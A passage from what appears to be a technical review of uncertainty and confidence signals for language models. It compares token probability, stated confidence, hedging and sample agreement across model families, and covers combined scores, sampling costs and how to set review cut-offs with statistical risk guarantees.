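Token-based scores on the action did best, and they needed no extra samples. As with option letters, sampling adds little when the model picks from a list and the software can read the probabilities directly. An entailment model may also be unreliable at detecting whether two short commands are equivalent. The study did not test stated confidence, so it can't show which of the three signals is best for agents.

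The AUROCs measure how well a signal ranks individual steps, and two signals with the same AUROC could differ in how well they predict whether a run will succeed. Steps from the same run are also related. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest that the model became more uncertain as failing runs went on, so some of the ranking may come from separating successful runs from failing ones, which wouldn't help find the first mistake.

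They then used the scores to decide when a larger model should take over a step. The table gives results for 400 ALFWorld tasks, with perplexity as the signal and GPT-5.2 as the larger model.

| System | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| GPT-5.2 on randomly chosen steps | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| GPT-5.2 on high-perplexity steps | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

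Using perplexity to choose which steps to hand to GPT-5.2 matched GPT-5.2's own success rate with about 15% as many calls to it. But choosing steps at random, with almost the same number of calls, produced about 70% of the improvement over Qwen3-80B alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting a stronger model take some of the steps, and the 3.8-point difference between perplexity and random selection is within the uncertainty of the two estimates. The paper describes the added cost as modest, but the total was 76% higher than with Qwen3-80B alone. The increase was only 5% with Llama 3.3 70B, which was already more expensive on its own.

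On MiniGrid, a simulated maze with a locked door, the difference was even smaller, with 95.0% for perplexity and 93.0% for random selection. Both environments have a clear goal and a short list of commands, so the results may not hold for agents that edit software or use websites, where a single action can be a long piece of text.

The timing of the warnings may matter more than their number. In ALFWorld, the calls to the larger model came mostly late in the runs, after the small model had already gone off course. An agent warned late can still recover when it is searching for a missing object, but not when it has already made a payment it can't reverse. Agents should therefore ask for approval before every irreversible action, even when their confidence is high.

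## Differences between model families, sizes and training methods

A signal that ranks one model's answers well may do badly on another's. Most studies test only a few models, and each uses its own questions and prompts, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models. Tao and colleagues gave 80 models the same prompt and questions from MMLU-Pro, which have up to ten answer options.

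The model was prompted to give a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and to hedge its wording if it was unsure. Each response had three scores. Token probability was the length-normalized probability of the whole response, including the explanation. The stated number was the confidence the model gave. For the hedging score, Llama 4 Maverick rated how certain the response sounded with that number removed.

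All three scores apply to the same answers, so differences in accuracy can't explain the gaps between them. But the study dropped an average of 17% of responses because its software could not find an answer or a confidence score in them.

The six models in this table come from different developers and have nearly the same accuracy, which makes their AUROCs easier to compare. A dash means there were no valid token probabilities.

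| Model | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.652 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 78.4% | – | 0.757 | 0.718 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | – | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |

Stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones better for Grok 3 than for Gemini, by 0.07. With thousands of questions per model, that gap is too large to be chance. Token probability was the least effective signal wherever it was available.

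Tao and colleagues conclude that hedging consistently outperforms the other two scores, which is true on average but much less so for the more accurate models. Among 18 models that answered more than 75% of the questions correctly, the stated number had a higher AUROC than hedging for ten, a lower one for seven and the same for one. For less accurate models, hedging almost always beat the stated number. The averages also depend heavily on one family, since 29 of the entries are versions of Qwen3.

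### Larger models

The Qwen3 models had similar training, so they show the effect of size most clearly. They are also the only models on which the study tested agreement, which is the share of ten further samples that chose the same option as the graded response. The study left agreement out of the main comparison because repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. The models in this table ran with reasoning off.

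| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated number | Hedging | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.570 | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.616 | 0.584 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.572 | 0.712 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

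Of the four signals, agreement between repeated samples improved the most in AUROC from the smallest model to the largest. Lucky guesses explain some of this rise, because with ten answer options they limit AUROC to about 0.83 at the smallest model's accuracy and 0.98 at the largest's. Tao and colleagues call the AUROC gain from repeated sampling relatively marginal. Agreement beat hedging by only 0.002 at 8B, but by 0.112 at 32B, which could easily justify the extra samples.

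In the Qwen3 family, the AUROC of stated confidence was close to chance for the smallest model and stopped improving at about 8B. In other families it kept improving with size, from 0.513 for Gemma 3 1B to 0.718 for Gemma 3 27B, and from 0.599 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.712 for Llama 3.1 405B. The AUROC of token probability did not improve as consistently with size, and was lower for Qwen3 8B than for Qwen3 1.7B. A compressed copy of the 8B model scored 0.571, almost the same as the original, so the drop is probably not random variation in one run.

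Hedging separated correct from incorrect answers better for the small models than for the large ones because the small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to rate such responses as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. The better separation therefore came partly from detecting malformed answers, which a simple format check might also find, and not from small models being better at expressing doubt.

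The judge may also have been grading the answers for correctness. It saw the question and the explanation, and it answered 79% of the same questions correctly when tested on them. It could therefore have given wrong answers low ratings, even though its instructions were to judge only how certain the response sounded. The study's check of the judge can't rule this out, because it used statements the judge couldn't verify, such as whether someone's boss owns a blue car. A team that uses a stronger model to score hedging should test whether the score still separates correct answers from incorrect ones when the judge can't see the question.

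The 32B results also show that a system can improve even when its AUROC falls. When the system submitted the majority answer instead of a single response, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.817 to 0.783. Voting removes many of the errors that disagree with the other samples, which are the easiest to detect from agreement. But accuracy rose from 69.7% to 72.3%. The AUGRC formula given earlier yields 0.082 for the majority answer and 0.085 for the single response, so the majority answer is slightly better overall.

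Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. With reasoning off, it beat the ordinary 32B model by about 0.04 on each of the three single-response scores, but had a lower agreement score (0.789 compared with 0.817). One pair of models is too little evidence to prefer either design.

Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, usually changed AUROC by less than 0.02. A team that quantizes a model can probably keep using the same confidence signal, though it should measure AUROC again if the model is small.

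### Training after the base model

Developers train a base model further, or "post-train" it, so that it follows instructions and produces answers people prefer. The table compares six Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions, using averages calculated from the study's results.

| Score | AUROC, base | AUROC, post-trained | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
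| Token probability | 0.571 | 0.641 | 0.356 | 0.410 |
| Stated number | 0.601 | 0.658 | 0.445 | 0.397 |
| Hedging | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.307 | 0.302 |

Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved both calibration and ranking for all three scores. Their detailed results contradict this for token probability, whose calibration got worse in all six pairs, though its AUROC improved in five. On average, token probabilities became more useful for choosing answers to review, which calibration alone would not show.

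In Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, described earlier, DPO had the opposite effect, slightly lowering AUROC and improving calibration. They started from a model that had already been post-trained, and they mostly scored a single label instead of a whole response. Neither study supports a general rule that preference training makes token probabilities useless for ranking answers. Qwen3's post-training combined several stages, so the comparison can't show which stage caused the change.

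### Turning on reasoning

Reasoning had a larger effect than post-training. The next table shows the average AUROC of eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 235B, with reasoning off and on.

| Score | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Stated number | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Hedging | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Token probability improved for all eight models and became the best of the three scores for five of them. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini shows a similar change. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.654 in the ordinary version and 0.751 in the reasoning version, while hedging's AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.715.

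Reasoning models often reached the token limit before they gave an answer, and the study dropped those responses, so the AUROCs describe only the responses that finished. Phi-4-reasoning had an accuracy of 91.5%, well above the 84.6% of DeepSeek's reasoning model, perhaps because many of its failures on hard questions were excluded.

Token probability can also look useless for reasoning models when it is measured only on the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* measured the probability of the option letter, adjusted using a separate set of questions, and compared it with a confidence rating on a ten-step verbal scale. The table shows AUROC for MMLU-Pro and for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that the study converted to four-option multiple choice.

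| Model | SimpleQA, letter probability | SimpleQA, verbal rating | MMLU-Pro, letter probability | MMLU-Pro, verbal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.623 | 0.560 | 0.671 | 0.597 |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 0.660 | 0.533 | 0.800 | 0.637 |
| GPT-4o | 0.742 | 0.587 | 0.728 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off | 0.734 | 0.557 | 0.714 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
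| Gemini 3 Flash preview, reasoning on | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Without reasoning, the probability of the answer letter did better than the verbal rating in all eight comparisons. It also did better than a stated confidence from 0 to 100, whose AUROC ranged from 0.502 to 0.675. With reasoning, the verbal rating did better than letter probability in four of seven comparisons, including both models' results on SuperGPQA, a harder multiple-choice test. In these comparisons, Gemini's letter probability did better on the two easier datasets and worse on the two harder ones.

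For Qwen3 235B with reasoning on, the results depended heavily on which tokens the probability came from. On MMLU-Pro, the probability of the answer letter had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Tao and colleagues averaged token probabilities over the whole response and measured 0.761 for the same model and benchmark. The prompts and selection of questions differed, but the gap fits the earlier point that a model has often settled on its answer before it writes the letter. When a model reasons first, a team with access to token probabilities should use those from more of the response than the final answer.

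### Confidence and the decision to answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* also examined what a verbal rating measures, if it is only weakly related to correctness. After a model had answered and rated its confidence, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The rating predicted this choice much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the rating's AUROC was 0.80 for the choice and 0.53 for correctness. The letter's probability predicted the choice and correctness about equally well on average.

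If a model withholds every answer it rates below some level, the rating will predict its choices perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness. The study therefore removed the part of the verbal rating that letter probability could account for and tested the remainder. In the models without reasoning, the remainder predicted the choice with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49. The rating seems to contain information about the model's willingness to stand by its answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

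The gap between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was also positive in 15 of 16 comparisons across four reasoning models. The evidence about its cause is weaker for these models, because letter probability is a poor measure of their knowledge.

Activations in Gemma 4 support the same interpretation. A classifier using activations from just after the model answered, before it was given the question about withholding, predicted the model's later choice with an AUROC of 0.94. A similar classifier for correctness reached only 0.66.

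These results are a reason not to let a model select its own answers for review. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones, while Gemma 4 withheld only 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. Removing a cautionary sentence from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's overall rate of withholding from 72% to 35%. A team that sets its own threshold on a score at least controls how many answers go to review.

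### When a more probable answer gets a lower score

In some reasoning models, a high probability on the final answer may even count against it. Althoubi, whose comparison of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off appears in the section on mathematics, combined six signals in a weighted sum that predicts correctness. The fit used answers to MATH-500. These are the weights for agreement and for the log-probability of the answer tokens:

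| Model | Agreement | Answer log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | +1.943 | +0.129 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | +1.018 | −0.176 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | +1.970 | −0.080 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | +1.149 | −0.379 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.573 | +0.298 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +1.311 | +0.211 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | +1.068 | −0.101 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | +0.830 | −0.249 |

Turning on reasoning lowered the weight on log-probability by about 0.30 in both the 8B and 32B models. This changed the 8B model's weight from positive to negative, while the 32B model's weight was already slightly negative with reasoning off. The weight was also negative for both Olmo models, which always reason, and positive for both Gemma models, which have no reasoning training.

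Althoubi suggests that when the chain of reasoning has already settled the answer, the probability of the answer tokens measures how firmly fixed that answer is, and that a firmly fixed wrong answer is a bad sign. This explains why log-probability would stop being useful, but not fully why its weight would turn negative. A negative weight would also require wrong answers to be firmly fixed more often than right answers with similar values on the other signals, which the study does not test directly.

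Each weight measures what a signal adds once the other five are known, so the negative weight on log-probability does not show that high-probability answers are usually wrong, although the paper's abstract implies this. High probability could go with correct answers overall and still get a negative weight if, among answers with the same agreement, the more probable ones were wrong more often. The weights also have no confidence intervals, and with reasoning on, the 8B model gave few wrong answers to fit them to. The results justify checking on labelled answers whether higher log-probability goes with correct or incorrect answers, but they do not justify reversing the signal without that check.

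### Moving a scorer to another family

A team that changes models may want to keep the scorer it fitted to the old one. Althoubi fitted the six-signal scorer to each family's answers on MATH-500 and tested it on the other four benchmarks. Each cell below gives the AUROC, then the calibration error.

| Fitted on | Tested on Gemma 3 | Tested on Olmo 3 | Tested on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.819 / 0.148 | 0.837 / 0.343 | 0.728 / 0.142 |
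| Olmo 3 | 0.813 / 0.264 | 0.870 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.152 |
| Qwen3 | 0.806 / 0.189 | 0.864 / 0.097 | 0.843 / 0.099 |

Scorers transferred to another model family mostly ranked answers about as well as the scorer fitted to that family. Five of the six had AUROCs within 0.034 of the fitted scorer's. The exception was the Gemma scorer on Qwen3, whose AUROC was 0.115 lower than the Qwen3 scorer's. Gemma's positive weights on log-probability may be part of the reason, since three of the four Qwen3 weights were clearly or slightly negative.

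Calibration transferred less reliably. On Olmo, the Gemma scorer still ranked answers well, but its calibration error was 3.5 times that of Olmo's own scorer. The Qwen3 scorer, however, was as well calibrated on Olmo as Olmo's own. A team that reviews a fixed number of the lowest-scoring answers may be able to keep its old scorer after a quick check of AUROC. If it uses a fixed cut-off, such as accepting everything above 0.9, it needs labelled answers from the new model to reset it.

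### Evidence on newer models

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. The commitment experiment measured letter probability and a verbal rating for a newer closed model, Gemini 3 Flash preview, but did not measure agreement. Dai and Wang's results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, given earlier, are for stated confidence, and He and colleagues' results for Claude Opus 4.5 are for agreement on program behaviour. The tasks and models differ too much to combine these results into a ranking of the three signals.

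Agreement among sampled answers has worked across several model families, so it is a sensible signal to test first on a model that lacks a direct comparison of signals. Althoubi tested eight model configurations, and for each one the entropy of eight sampled answers averaged an AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 over five benchmarks. The AUROC of answer-token entropy was far less stable. For Olmo 3 Think 32B alone, it was 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME.

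## Combining signals and choosing the number of samples

A score that combines agreement and stated confidence may rank answers better than either signal alone. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so most answers tie. Stated confidence takes more values and can break those ties. The two signals may also fail on different questions. A model may repeat a wrong answer in every sample but report lower confidence in it, or report high confidence in an answer that differs from the one in its next sample.

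### An equal-weight average

Del and colleagues tested the simplest combination:

combined score = ½ × agreement + ½ × mean stated confidence

The mean stated confidence covers only the samples that gave the majority answer. Suppose a model answers a question twice, gives the same answer both times, and states 90% confidence the first time and 80% the second. Agreement is 1, the mean stated confidence is 0.85, and the combined score is 0.925. If the two answers differ, agreement is 0.5, and Del and colleagues pick one answer at random and use only its stated confidence.

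The example above is question B in this invented set of four.

| Question | Agreement | Mean stated confidence | Combined score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.925 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 0.80 | 0.900 | No |
| D | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.700 | No |

Agreement can't separate C from the correct answers, and stated confidence ranks D above B. Each signal alone has an AUROC of 0.75, and their average has an AUROC of 1. Unlike the five-reply score from Hobelsberger and colleagues, the average also distinguishes between unanimous answers.

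### Results by subject

Del and colleagues tested three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. Three tasks were in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects such as economics and engineering, and six in a humanities group that includes law and business. They drew ten answers per question, repeatedly picked one, two, five or eight of them, and averaged the AUROC over tasks and models.

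| Subject | Signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
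| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the combined score with two samples beat either signal alone with eight. The improvement appeared across models. In science, replacing one stated confidence with the two-sample combination added 0.058 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.071 for Qwen3 and 0.064 for DeepSeek.

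The second sample improves the ranking of answers but not their accuracy. If two answers match, the vote returns the same answer, and if they differ, the random choice is right no more often than a single sample would be. With eight samples, voting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.0% in science and from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics, so the eight-sample AUROCs are computed on a slightly different set of answers.

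Combining the signals seems to help most in mathematics, where the gain over one stated confidence is 0.129, compared with 0.064 in the other two groups. Del and colleagues suggest that this fits the heavy use of mathematics in training reasoning models. But much of the difference comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems and makes up a third of the mathematics average. Without AIME, the gain in mathematics is 0.079.

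### Exceptions to the averages

Del and colleagues write that agreement does not overtake stated confidence within eight samples, which is true of the averages, but agreement was ahead on four of the 17 tasks. The table shows those four tasks and GPQA.

| Task | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.941 |
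| Law | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.681 |
| Physics | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.838 |
| Engineering | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| GPQA | 0.808 | 0.754 | 0.803 | 0.821 |

On AIME, law and GPQA, the two-sample combination also did slightly worse than the better single signal with eight samples. The AIME figures are unreliable because gpt-oss-20b got 98.2% of the problems right with eight samples, which leaves about one error to rank.

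Law is a more worrying case because it has 1,101 questions and the models got only about half of them right. Stated confidence was weak there for every model, and averaging eight reports raised its AUROC only from 0.574 to 0.594. It was the worse signal for law even though it did well on average, so the average would be a poor guide for a legal team choosing a signal.

The opposite happened with Qwen3 on GSM8K. Agreement reached only 0.597 with eight samples, and voting raised accuracy by just 0.3 percentage points, which suggests that the model repeated most of its errors. Stated confidence reached 0.777 and the combined score 0.780, so nearly all the useful information came from the stated numbers.

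Longer reasoning may partly explain why agreement does poorly with few samples. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort and compared the two at equal token budgets in mathematics, physics and psychology. Agreement was markedly worse at ranking answers at high effort, while stated confidence still ranked them well.

### Weights and prompts

Equal weights are arbitrary, so Del and colleagues varied the weight on agreement from 0 to 1. AUROC hardly changed except at the two ends, where only one signal was left.

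With two samples, giving agreement more than equal weight should leave the ranking almost unchanged, as long as stated confidence keeps enough weight to break ties. Under equal weights, full agreement already adds 0.25 to the score compared with a split, so a unanimous answer can rank below a split one only if its stated confidence is more than 50 points lower. Such gaps are rare when models report mostly high numbers. In effect, agreement sorts the answers into two groups, and stated confidence orders the answers within each group.

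The rank correlation between the two signals (Kendall's τ) was lowest with two samples and in mathematics, and it rose with more samples. This fits the large early gains from combining the signals. But a low correlation alone doesn't make a signal useful to combine with agreement, since random numbers would also correlate poorly with it.

The wording of the confidence request mattered less than adding a second sample. In the main experiments, Del and colleagues told the model to treat its answer as fixed and report its certainty. They compared this with a plain request for confidence and a request to check the reasoning. They tried each request either in the original reply or in a second pass, where the model read the full reasoning trace.

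| Request | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, same reply | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Check the reasoning, same reply | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Report felt certainty, same reply | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Plain, second pass | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Check the reasoning, second pass | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Look for signs of doubt, second pass | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

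The science and humanities columns cover only some of the tasks in those groups. The prompt in the main experiments was the weakest of the three same-reply versions in mathematics and science, so the baseline there may be a little too low. But no prompt came close to the combined score's 0.842 in mathematics with two samples. The differences in mathematics may be partly noise from AIME. A second pass can use up to 60,000 tokens, so a team that has the compute for one would usually do better to draw a second answer instead.

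### A fitted scorer that gained nothing

Althoubi had much less success with the six-signal scorer from the previous section, whose weights came from MATH-500. The scorer combined agreement, answer log-probability, a probe, answer-token entropy, length and a count of hedging words. Its AUROC was on average 0.0118 higher than that of agreement alone across all five benchmarks, including MATH-500. Without MATH-500, it was 0.0003 lower, and only three of the eight model configurations improved.

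Different baselines explain part of the contrast between Del and colleagues' results and Althoubi's. Del and colleagues measured their largest gains against a single stated confidence, whereas Althoubi compared the scorer with agreement among eight samples. But Del and colleagues' combination also clearly outperformed agreement when both used eight samples, by 0.090 in mathematics, 0.065 in science and 0.057 in the humanities.

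The choice of signals is a more likely explanation. Althoubi's six signals did not include stated confidence, which added so much when combined with agreement in the other study. The fitted weights on hedging and answer entropy were close to zero for nearly every model, so those two signals contributed little. Agreement alone also scored higher in Althoubi's tests, at 0.845 to 0.898, which left less room for improvement.

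Fitted weights may also fail to transfer between tasks. Weights that suit MATH-500, where reasoning models make few errors and agreement detects most of them, may not suit multiple-choice science questions. An equal-weight average has no fitted weights to transfer.

On the four benchmarks not used for fitting, the four reasoning configurations gained 0.014 on average and the other four lost about as much, which is why the overall average is almost zero. Althoubi does not discuss this split. Eight configurations are too few to establish a pattern, but a fitted scorer may be worth trying on a reasoning model. A team should fit it on some of its own labelled answers, test it on others, and keep it only if it beats the equal-weight average.

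A broader comparison also suggests that combining signals is worth trying, though it may not give the best results. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested 24 methods that need only a model's text, using four models and four dataset settings. No method was best everywhere, but those that combined several signals did well under most conditions.

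### Multiplying probability and consistency

A team with access to token probabilities can combine them with agreement instead of asking for a stated confidence. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply two measures of uncertainty in the submitted answer:

uncertainty = −ln(sequence probability) × average dissimilarity to the samples

Suppose an answer has a sequence probability of 0.5, so the first term is 0.69. If its average similarity to the samples is 0.8, its dissimilarity is 0.2 and its uncertainty is 0.14. If the similarity is 0.3, the uncertainty rises to 0.49. Perplexity or mean token entropy can replace the first term.

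The experiments tested three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarization. These are the PRRs for Llama 3.1 8B's greedy answers.

| Score | Questions | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.328 |
| Average similarity among the samples | 0.406 | 0.302 | 0.081 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.343 | 0.033 |
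| CoCoA with sequence probability | 0.451 | 0.519 | 0.378 |

Multiplying the token-based score by dissimilarity improved on the score alone in 53 of 54 comparisons across all models, tasks and versions, but the choice of token-based score still matters. When the system submitted the most probable of several samples, CoCoA with sequence probability scored lower on Llama's questions (0.484) than perplexity alone (0.532).

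Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two terms, which worked less well, possibly because −ln(sequence probability) has no upper limit and can outweigh a dissimilarity between 0 and 1. But when every sample matches the answer exactly, the dissimilarity is 0, so the product is also 0, however improbable the answer's tokens were. The score then can't separate a wrong answer from a right one. This matters most for option letters and numbers, where exact matches are common. For those, a team could also test a sum with both terms on the same scale.

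### What another sample is worth

The value of extra samples depends on how many errors they remove and what each call costs. Suppose a reasoning model answers 1,000 science questions and a team can review 200 of the answers. The calculation below uses the average accuracies and AUROCs from Del and colleagues' science tasks, and assumes that reviewers recognize every error they see. To convert an AUROC into a number of errors caught, it also assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

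| Samples and score | Extra calls | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stated confidence | 0 | 209 | 90 | 119 |
| 2, combined | 1,000 | 209 | 106 | 103 |
| 8, combined | 7,000 | 190 | 104 | 86 |

Adding a second sample catches about 17 more errors before rounding and takes roughly 60 extra calls per error. Going from two samples to eight reduces the remaining errors by another 17 but takes about 360 extra calls per error. Reviewers catch slightly fewer errors with eight samples than with two because voting has already corrected 19 of them. On the same assumptions, agreement alone with eight samples would leave 103 errors, as many as the combined score with two.

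Reasoning makes these calls use many more tokens. In Althoubi's tests, Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 4,896 tokens per MMLU-Pro question with reasoning on and 1,136 with it off. At 4,896 tokens per sample, the second sample uses about 290,000 tokens per additional error caught, and the next six use about 1.8 million per error avoided.

The alternative to drawing more samples is to pay for more reviews. With one sample, reviewers would have to check about 256 answers instead of 200 to leave only 103 errors, so the 1,000 extra calls for a second sample save about 56 reviews. The next 6,000 calls, which bring the total to eight samples, save about 52 more. If a call costs one cent and a review costs a dollar, the second sample costs $10 and saves about $56, while the next six cost $60 and save about $52. At five dollars a review, those six would save about $260.

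More samples are also easier to justify when voting corrects many errors. Increasing the number of samples from two to eight raised average accuracy from 81.2% to 86.8% on AIME, but only from 94.1% to 94.8% on GSM8K. A team can measure this effect by sampling eight answers to each of a few hundred of its own questions, then computing accuracy and errors caught with random subsets of two and five answers and with all eight.

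## Setting a review threshold and checking the answers it lets through

Once a team has chosen a signal, it has to set the score below which answers go to a reviewer. It should set this cut-off using answers to its own questions, because a public benchmark rarely has the same mix of questions. The procedure has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of answers from the real workload and have people label each one right or wrong.
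2. Compute every available signal on these answers, and count the errors each would catch with the number of reviews the team can afford.
3. Choose a cut-off for the best signal, based on either the review budget or the highest selective risk the team can tolerate.
4. Label a fresh random sample and measure selective risk at that cut-off, without adjusting it.
5. Repeat the process whenever the model, the prompt or the type of question changes.

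Suppose the first sample has 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and the team can review 30% of its workload. If the 300 lowest-scoring answers include 160 of the errors, the other 700 contain 40, so the selective risk is 40/700, or 5.7%. Reviewing 300 answers at random would find about 60 errors and leave a risk of about 20%.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the general formula:

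selective risk = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught) / (1 − share of answers reviewed)

In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.057, or 5.7%. Few signals perform this well. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a signal needs an AUROC of about 0.90 to catch 160 of the 200 errors. A signal with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 117 and leave a risk of 11.9%.

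Like AUROC, the estimated share of errors caught is less precise when the sample has few errors. An estimate of 80% has a margin of about 6 percentage points either way with 200 errors, and about 18 points with 20 errors.

The second step counts errors caught because signals with the same AUROC can catch different numbers of errors. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends on the share of errors caught, averaged over every share of answers reviewed, from nothing to everything. They had models check their own mathematics answers and compared two scores from the same check, the probability of "yes" and a correctness probe. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, they could not establish a difference in AUROC, but with 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

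The last step matters because, in the same study, a probe trained on one dataset always had a lower AUROC on the other dataset than a probe trained on that second dataset. The two setups also differed in numerical precision and token limits, so the drop can't be attributed to the questions alone.

When a cut-off is chosen to meet a target error rate, taking the most permissive one that meets it on the labelled answers favours cut-offs that were lucky in that sample. Suppose the signal is useless, every answer has a 6% chance of being wrong, and the target is 5%. No cut-off can meet the target on future answers, but the top-scoring answer is right in 94% of samples, and a cut-off that lets through only that answer then shows no errors. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an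 exact case in which a published rule of this kind misses its target, even though the labelled and future answers come from the same source.

### Selective risk with a statistical guarantee

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to choose a cut-off with a guarantee. The user supplies a labelled sample, a confidence score, a target risk and δ, the acceptable probability that the true risk exceeds the calculated bound. The method tries a short series of cut-offs by binary search, 10 of them for a sample of 1,000. At each one it counts the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, k. It then solves for b, the highest error rate that is still plausible given so few errors:

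Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / (number of cut-offs tried), summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers from n. A cut-off passes if b is below the target.

For example, a cut-off might accept 500 of the 1,000 labelled answers, including 10 wrong ones. The observed risk is 2%, but with δ at 5% the bound is 4.2%. If the team had already chosen this cut-off on other data and tested nothing else, the same counts would give a bound of 3.4%. Testing a single, already chosen cut-off on new answers gives a tighter bound and a less biased estimate of the risk.

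Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers, with δ set to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a target error rate of 2%, the classifier accepted 85% of held-out images and mislabeled 1.5% of those it accepted.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled and future answers are independent draws from the same source, the model and the score stay fixed, and the labels are right. The score doesn't have to be good, but a poor one may leave very few answers the method can safely accept. The published proof is only a sketch, and it treats each cut-off as fixed in advance, although the search uses the labels to choose the next one. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing a list of cut-offs before anyone looks at the labels and correcting for the length of the whole list.

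The main guarantee from Wang and colleagues controls risk only on average over all the labelled samples a team might have drawn, so the risk at a cut-off chosen from one particular sample can still exceed the target. For long texts, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses a labelled set of prompts to choose a cut-off for individual claims.

### Auditing the accepted answers

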